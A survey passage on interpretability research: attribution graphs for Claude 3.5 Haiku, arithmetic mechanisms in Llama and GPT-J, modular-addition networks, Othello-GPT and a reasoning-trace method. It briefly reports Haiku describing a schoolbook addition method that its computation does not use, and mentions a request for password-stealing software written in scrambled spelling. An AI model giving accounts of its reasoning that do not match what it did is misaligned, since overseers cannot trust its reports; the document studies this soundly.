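Wu and Barez built circuits for single questions from a model's own parts. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, also explain one prompt at a time, but they build their explanations from features, which are easier to describe in words. They published two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method and tests much of it on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another and the next token.

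### A more readable replacement for the MLP blocks

The first step is to train a separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts what comes out of an MLP block from what goes in, so it can stand in for a step of the computation. Each of its features belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream there, but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP block and all later ones:

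a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, a(k) is the activity of that layer's features, and ŷ(l) is the predicted MLP output at layer l. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both prediction errors and feature activity, so that few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

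Replacing the MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study. They add an error term to each prediction, equal to the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs on that prompt. They also hold the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run.

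The corrected version, called the local replacement model, matches the original exactly on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the explanation. Even with a transcoder that always predicted zero, the two would match, because the error terms would supply the entire MLP output.

### From thousands of features to a diagram

Once the attention weights are fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

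influence of s on t = activity of s × weight from s to t

The influences on a feature add up to its input before JumpReLU. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature, −0.5 from another feature and 1 from an error term. Its input is 3.5. Ignoring signs, the influences total 4.5, and the error term accounts for 22% of that. Error terms have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

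The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues convert the influences on each node into shares that sum to one, then multiply the shares along every path to the output. If "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to a feature that supplies 40% of the input to "Austin", that path has a strength of 0.2. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 connections.

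The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group related features by hand and label the groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so the last step is to test its predictions in the original model. The researchers suppress or boost a group of features and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They choose the groups and labels before seeing the results, so they can't adjust the labels to fit.

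Some of these tests cannot fail, however, because an intervention fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and the model runs normally only after that layer. Direct effects before it agree with the graph by construction. Ameisen and colleagues also usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most weight on changes in the model's output.

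### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do so by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both two-step reasoning through Texas and a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group both activate features that promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to the "Austin" features.

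Suppressing the "Dallas" features in Haiku made the "Texas" features less active but hardly changed the features that promote capitals. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made it give answers that were not capitals. One route therefore supplies information about the place, and the other about the kind of answer.

For a more specific test, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. They then ran the Dallas prompt with the "Texas" features suppressed and the "California" ones activated, and Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer, so the model must be able to look up the capital of whichever state its features represent. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states,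 but some needed stronger activation.

There is good evidence that Haiku can take both steps, but the swap does not show how much the original answer depended on the Texas step and how much on the shortcut. In such experiments, the researchers often have to set features to negative multiples of their original activity, or activate new ones well above their usual level. A strong enough intervention could override a shortcut that matters in the ordinary run.

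### Satisfying insight on a quarter of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying, so it does not mean that the method explains a quarter of Haiku's behaviour.

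Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the poem with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the "rabbit" features were suppressed there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", which suggests that it had selected a rhyme in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the features needed to detect the planning.

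On almost every prompt examined, Haiku used several mechanisms in parallel. For sums, for example, it uses separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Many of the active features are necessary but obvious, such as those indicating that a prompt is about numbers, and the published diagrams often omit them. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure how much of the model's behaviour these simplified diagrams can reproduce. The available scores apply to the transcoders and the fuller graphs.

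### How closely the replacement matches

The largest transcoder for Haiku has an average reconstruction error of 21.7% and 235 active features per token. The figures for the 18-layer research model are 11.5% and 88.

Without the corrections for individual prompts, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicts the same next token as the original model 50% of the time. This figure does not apply to Haiku, and it comes from a deliberately difficult test that includes only tokens the original model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence.

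Two further scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from features and input tokens rather than error terms. Completeness is the share of direct input to nodes that comes from features and tokens, with each node weighted by its importance to the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that runs all the way from the input tokens to the output. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, completeness is 80%, but the replacement score is 64% after two steps and 51% after three. An example graph for the research model scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

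Pruning lowers these scores. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, completeness falls from 0.87 in a graph with 236 nodes to 0.70 in the 55-node graph produced by the default setting.

High scores on both measures would not prove that the replacement works the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked the effects in exactly the right order.

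Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes inside the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the directions of the two responses had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The gap widened considerably over the following layers, as the error limits did in the crosscoder proofs. They conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

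### Why the features span several layers

Earlier attempts to build circuits from sparse-autoencoder features often produced graphs that were hard to read. One team tried to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 small, using gradients to estimate how each feature affected later ones. For each of five prompts, they looked at the most influential feature near the output. Only two of these features matched the model's most likely next token. One of them was a feature for closing brackets after "Copyright (C". When the team traced those two back through the model, they mostly reached features whose meaning was unclear.

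They concluded that features fitted to one place in the model at a time could not be combined into a full explanation, and that features spanning several layers were probably necessary. Their experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion because it covered only five prompts and did not test a cross-layer transcoder on them.

Ameisen and colleagues offer some support. On the example graph where the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement, separate transcoders for each layer scored only 0.37, with almost the same completeness (0.78 against 0.80). Separate transcoders also produce longer paths. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they give a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder reduces to features in the first layer.

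The shorter path in the cross-layer graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the longer graph, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other over several layers. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of its mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders for separate layers, or even ordinary neurons, can give useful insights, so spanning layers seems helpful but not necessary.

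### What the graphs leave out

Error terms sometimes hide the part of the computation that matters. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder probably predicts such text poorly because it is unusual.

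The graphs also take the attention weights as given. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but does not explain why the model attended to that word. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question connects the letter B to the answer "B" without explaining how the model identified B as correct. A larger transcoder would not solve this problem, because transcoders replace only the MLP blocks.

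Inactive features can matter too. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and these seem to be active by default. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. An ordinary graph displays only active features, so it omits the suppressed ones even though their inactivity helps explain why the model answers. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin. The analyst needs some idea of which comparison to make, because there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

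Lindsey and colleagues say their case studies prove that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate on prompts they haven't tried, but cannot guarantee it. They also warn that failing to find dangerous reasoning with this method would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily miss it.

### Explaining where attention goes

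In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the missing account of attention. Like Franco and colleagues, they split a head's attention score into smaller terms, but theirs correspond to pairs of sparse-autoencoder features:

score(q, k) = sum over i and j of aᵢ(q) aⱼ(k) (fᵢᵀ Ω fⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

As before, q is the attending position, k is the attended position, and Ω is the head's query-key matrix. Each feature i has an activity aᵢ and a direction fᵢ. If 100 features are active at each position, one attention score involves 10,000 feature pairs, which the researchers sort by size.

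For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end of the prompt attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues selected between 3% and 10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features that these heads read at "Sally", after which the model suggested generic names for aunts. When they also froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that in the ordinary model, later heads compensate for the altered heads, much as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

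In the multiple-choice example, the relevant heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct, especially when the context calls for a choice. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening these features at option B and adding them to other options. They report that the results supported their account. The explanation therefore also covers the signal that leads the model to the letter it copies.

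A position's score only partly explains why a head attends to it, because softmax makes positions compete. A head may attend to B because B has a high score or because something lowers the scores of A and C. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores for every position but have no automatic way to find the important competitors. They also had to replace the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer. This limits each connection to a single step of attention but makes influences through the MLP blocks nonlinear, so those parts of the graph may depend more on the particular prompt.

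### Grouping features without a human analyst

According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced analyst can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one to two hours, and tests take more time. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, also cite about two hours per prompt and try to automate the grouping of the graph's features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the graphs to models that also take images as input, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

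Birardi and Paulo use a language model to write a few variations on the original prompt, then record where each feature is most active. A feature that is always most active on the word "Texas" gets the label "Texas". A later feature that is most active just before "Austin" gets the label "Say (Austin)". The labels follow fixed rules, so an analyst can check why a feature ended up in a group.

They applied this to the Dallas question in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The method put 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A public graph labelled by a person scored 0.70 and 0.30, but it used only 21 features in five groups, so the comparison does not show that the automatic groups are better chosen.

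To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one answer and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model switched to the new answer. They did this for questions about US capitals and three other subjects. As a control, they used random features from the same layers in the same numbers.

| What the question asks for | Swaps tried | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
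|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The groups capture something that random features do not. The swaps tell us less about the intermediate steps, because for each pair Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital features and kept the best. Amplifying "Say (Austin)" can make a model say "Austin" whether or not it normally identifies Texas first. Lindsey and colleagues' swap is better evidence for the two-step mechanism because it changed only the state. However, Birardi and Paulo let attention respond to their changes, which makes a successful swap more convincing than one with attention held fixed.

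### Looking for structure across prompts

Faster grouping would still leave one graph per prompt. Combining the graphs by looking for recurring features is difficult because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. As with Li and Subramani's feature circuits, two graphs can therefore share few features and still describe the same mechanism. Larger transcoders capture more of the computation but make this problem worse.

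Another approach uses the transcoder's weights, some of which connect features in the same way on every prompt. Because millions of features share the residual stream, however, there are also large weights between features that are never active together and so never influence each other in practice. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the average activity of the source feature when the target is active:

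adjusted weight from i to j = V × average(aᵢ aⱼ) ÷ average(aⱼ)

where V is the original weight and the average gives more importance to cases where the target j is strongly active. If V is 2 and the source has an average activity of 3 in those cases, the adjusted weight is 6. If the two are never active together, it is zero.

Adjusting the weights made many connections easier to interpret, but it also removes those through which one feature always keeps another inactive. The mechanism behind "can't answer" could therefore be missing from a summary based on these weights, just as it is from a single graph. The adjusted weights also leave out influence through attention.

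An independent analyst ignored the meaning of the features and counted patterns of connections in 99 public graphs, then compared them with randomised graphs. In all 99, it was unusually common for one node to influence another both directly and through a third, as "Dallas" influences "Austin" directly and through "Texas". The overall mix of patterns was similar for arithmetic, code, factual questions and other tasks, so this regularity holds across many prompts but can't explain what makes one task different from another.

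Anthropic's more recent work looks for a shared format in which a model represents intermediate results. In July 2026, it published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the tool averages how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final vectors at the current and later positions, over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J that translates an internal state h into a ranked list of words:

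word probabilities = softmax(U · norm(J h))

where norm rescales the vector and U converts it to logits. The words are those that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five, and the list includes "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Each word has its own direction in the residual stream, and only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that these directions connect with the model's weights more broadly than others do, as expected of a format that many circuits share. When activity along these directions was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at complex internal reasoning.

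If this is right, circuits for different prompts may exchange information in the same format even when they share few features, which would give researchers a better basis for comparing them. But the lens cannot replace the graphs, because it identifies a concept without showing how the model computed it. It also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, gives mostly unreadable results in about the first third of the layers, and leaves out most of the model's features.

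## Arithmetic and board games: many small rules or one algorithm

Claude 3.5 Haiku used several mechanisms in parallel on almost every prompt, and the graphs for different prompts often had few features in common. This could be a weakness of the method, or the model may really use many small rules that each apply to some inputs. If so, a list of rules is the correct explanation. Arithmetic and board games are good tests of this, because people know compact algorithms for both and can check whether a model uses one.

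### Sorting neurons into rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 – 68 =". Most of their results are for Llama3-8B, a model from Meta that reads each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. To find the parts involved, they took one attention head or MLP block at a time and replaced its values with those from a random other prompt, such as "21 + 17 =".

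In the resulting circuit, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the "=" sign, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. Addition, subtraction and division need six heads each, and multiplication needs 20. The circuit's average faithfulness is 0.96. This score is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, so it doesn't measure the share of answers the circuit gets right. For example, if the right answer has a logit of 24 and a wrong one has 25, the ratio is 0.96 even though the circuit answers wrongly.

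About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLP blocks are enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons is active and found five types of rule.

| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | The answer has a 5 in the tens place |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same |
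| Several answers (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

An algorithm then matched neurons to rules. For a neuron to match a rule that covers 1,000 prompts, at least 600 of those prompts must be among the neuron's top 1,000. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator follow at least one rule. The threshold is fairly lenient, and Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that the types reflect patterns people find easy to recognise.

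### One subtraction as a vote

Each rule raises the logits of the answers that fit it, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total. The table shows how this could work for 226 – 68 = 158, with each rule adding one point to every answer that fits it. The range rule comes from a real neuron in Llama3-8B, and the other three are invented examples of the types above.

| Rule | 158 | 168 | 153 | 258 |
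|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder of 2 after division by 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

No single rule determines the answer, but together they favour 158. Removing the range rule still leaves 158 ahead of 258 by three votes to two, but removing the remainder rule as well leaves them tied.

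The ablation results are consistent with the model using many small rules. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the researchers examined.

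These neurons also seem fairly specific to arithmetic, unlike the circuits of heads and MLP blocks that Li and Subramani found. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), earlier work showed that removing arithmetic neurons severely damages arithmetic but leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected.

Removing the neurons showed that they matter for the prompts their rules cover. But the neurons kept their real activity until the researchers removed them, so the experiments don't measure how often the model would be right if every neuron followed its rule exactly.

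### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more unified procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the internal state for a number a is close to a weighted combination of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The cosine and sine place the number on a circle that repeats every T numbers. Together with the straight-line term a, the circles form a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model combines their positions on each circle, as on a clock face. For 36 + 59, this gives:

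| Period T | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 turn | 4/5 turn | 0 | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 turn | 9/10 turn | 5/10 turn | The last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 turn | 59/100 turn | 95/100 turn | The last two digits are 95 |

A perfectly precise model would need only the circle with period 100, but neighbouring numbers are just 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, so a small error there is less likely to change the last digit. In a preliminary test, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers along it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80%.

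They tested the helix by patching it into GPT-J in place of the real internal state. Copying the real state for the first number from one sum into a run on a different sum raised the logit of the original sum's correct answer by up to 8.34 on average. The fitted helix raised it by up to 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by only 3.09.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers to the "=" sign. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a formula made of linear and cosine terms to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons. Replacing the real values with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of these neurons' performance. This is a more demanding test than ablation, because the model has to run on values computed from the formula.

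Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks use trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they could not isolate this computation, which is central to their account. The sum helix also explains less in Llama3.1-8B, which they think probably uses modified algorithms.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found separate paths for the sum's approximate size and its last digit. On the first path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

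The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and the model uses it in many contexts. For example, it is active when Haiku predicts the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. This is good evidence that the feature performs a reusable step and does not just recognise a familiar sum.

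When Haiku was asked how it got 95, its answer gave the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this method in the graph. They suggest that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to calculate them.

### Whether the three accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the level of description. A neuron whose input peaks once every ten values of the sum responds to one last digit, so it can also be described as a digit-pattern rule. A neuron with a period of 100 responds to a broad band of two-digit answers, much like a range rule. Haiku's two paths are similarly divided between the last digit and the approximate range of the answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also suggests that rule neurons may be fragments of circuits that process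 separate digits, although its evidence is a small exploratory analysis.

GPT-J's errors fit all three accounts. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, so the last digit is still correct. Failing to carry a 1 could also produce answers that are 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such errors were not significantly more common on sums that require carrying.

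Researchers still disagree about whether the rules are independent. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of memorised rules that each push the model towards an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the model first represents the sum in one shared format that later neurons use. The evidence for a shared format is good in GPT-J, which both teams studied, so the rules there are probably the same mechanism described at the level of neurons. The evidence is weaker in the Llama models, which Nikankin and colleagues mostly studied.

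The account of GPT-J does not explain how the model gets from two numbers to a representation of their sum. An addition table like Haiku's could provide this step, but nobody has shown that GPT-J contains one. The teams also used different problems. GPT-J got 23% of additions right in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used numbers up to 300, and 80.5% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's, which used smaller numbers and added an instruction to the prompt. All these models can read a two-digit number as one token, except possibly Haiku, whose tokeniser Anthropic's paper does not describe. Models that read one digit at a time may need a different method.

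### The clock and the pizza

Training smaller networks on the same task can produce different procedures. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. Some used a normal attention head, while others gave every position the same fixed attention. Both kinds learned to place the numbers on circles, and both could reach 100% accuracy.

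The networks with normal attention add the angles of the two numbers, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. The networks with fixed attention use what they call the pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 give 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is closest to.

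For inputs a and b, the logits for a possible answer c on one circle are approximately

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, but so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10.

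An analyst can use this to tell the algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network therefore combines several imperfect copies of one algorithm, as Llama3-8B seems to combine imperfect rules.

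Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention gradually. Networks switched from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy had clearly circular representations, and the share was 6% to 12% among networks with two to four layers. The two algorithms that Zhong and colleagues analysed in detail therefore do not describe most of the successful networks.

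*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share a more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In the networks, each group of neurons responds to numbers at roughly regular intervals, such as every fourth number, and together the groups identify the answer.

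The two descriptions are compatible. The abstract one explains why both kinds of network succeed, but predicting which sums a network will get wrong after it loses a circle requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs far from the previous move.

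Othello-GPT is a transformer that predicts the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier moves. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes a version with eight layers and 25.3 million weights, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that more than 99% of the model's moves are legal.

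Kenneth Li and colleagues, who introduced the model, could read the board state from its internal activity only by using a small non-linear network as the probe. Nanda showed in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a linear probe also works if it classifies discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for black would need to reverse its reading every turn.

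Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, tested whether the model uses its representation of the board by changing the internal state along the directions that linear probes had learned. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board with almost perfect success, which is strong evidence that it uses the representation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes such findings as evidence that the model tracks the game rather than relying on superficial statistics.

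The result holds across several models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no probe trained on labelled boards.

### Local rules that compute the board

The probes show what the model represents but not how it computes that representation from a list of moves. Nikankin and colleagues cite 2024 research that concluded that Othello-GPT uses many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board. One piece of evidence was that the model's representation of the board often strengthens and weakens from layer to layer, as if separate rules were adding to it and subtracting from it. The 2024 researchers could not rule out that the model also learned a single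 compact algorithm.

One such rule is that if a player has just moved to C3, the opponent had a disc on D3 and the player already had one on E3, then D3 now belongs to the player. A complete set needs one rule for each combination of a starting square, a direction and a number of trapped discs. There are 960 such combinations, excluding those that start on the four central squares, which are occupied when the game begins.

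A programmer would replace all 960 rules with one instruction, to move outwards in each direction until reaching one of the player's own discs. Following this instruction takes several steps in sequence, whereas a network with eight layers can apply many rules at once. Using many rules may therefore be a sensible way to carry out the algorithm within the limits of the architecture.

This also means that the evidence on both sides can be right, because a set of local rules can compute an accurate board, which later layers then use to choose a move. But a model with separate rules may fail wherever it never learned the right one, while a model with a general procedure should handle a rare capture as well as a common one.

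### Whether a readable list is enough

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this idea to neural networks in general. It defines a heuristic as "a local, interpretable, and simple function" learned from the training data, such as a lookup or a logical test. Each layer contains several heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. On this view, a network can handle new situations by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training.

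The post does not require a unique list of heuristics for each model. By its standard, explaining every single run of a model in terms of heuristics would be a weak victory, and knowing all the heuristics and how they combine would be a strong one.

A commenter objected that logic gates are easy to understand one at a time, but a computer built from them is not. The author replied that automated tools could help and that people probably would not need to understand so many heuristics at once. The post also concedes that almost any computation can be broken down into simple functions if the list is long enough. To make the hypothesis testable, the commenter suggested limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five earlier ones. The author preferred to gather more evidence before committing to any.

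A discussion about simple ciphers shows why such limits matter. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, is unusually good at decoding text in which every letter is shifted 13 places, the most common cipher of this kind online. It also does better on short shifts than on long ones. A commenter took this second pattern as evidence of a general procedure, but the author replied that the same pattern would appear if the model had rules for shifting a letter by one place and could chain them only a few times. Without a limit on how rules combine, the hypothesis fits either result.

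The arithmetic results support the objection to some extent. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered prompts had more applicable rule neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. Knowing which rules apply is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will succeed. An analyst also needs to know how strongly each neuron responds and how the neurons' contributions add up, which readable labels don't show.

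## Reasoning models rerun from each sentence of their reasoning

Circuits and attribution graphs explain how a model chooses a single token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a hard question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. It comes before the answer and can change it, unlike an explanation the model gives afterwards.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, changed one sentence of a reasoning trace at a time to look for sentences with an outsized influence on the reasoning that follows, which they call thought anchors. A sentence often matches one step of reasoning, whereas a paragraph may combine several and a token is usually only a fragment of one.

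### Two sets of continuations

They studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and picked ten difficult ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each of the ten, they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that did not. The 20 traces average 144 sentences.

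To score a sentence S, they followed these steps:

1. Keep the problem and every sentence before S, and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation begins with a new sentence T in place of S and ends in a final answer.
2. Keep S as well, and let the model continue 100 times from there.
3. Discard the continuations from step 1 in which T means nearly the same as S, as judged by a separate model that measures how similar two sentences are.
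4. Compare the final answers in the two remaining sets.

The importance of S is

importance(S) = D(answers when T differs from S ‖ answers when S is kept)

D(p ‖ q) = sum over answers a of p(a) × ln(p(a) ÷ q(a))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose the model only ever gives one of two answers, and the continuations turn out like this:

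| Continuations | Number | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| S kept | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| S replaced by a different idea | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| S replaced by the same idea in other words | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The importance of S is 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2), or 0.38. If the analyst skipped step 3, 60 of the 100 answers in the comparison set would be correct, and the importance would be only 0.10.

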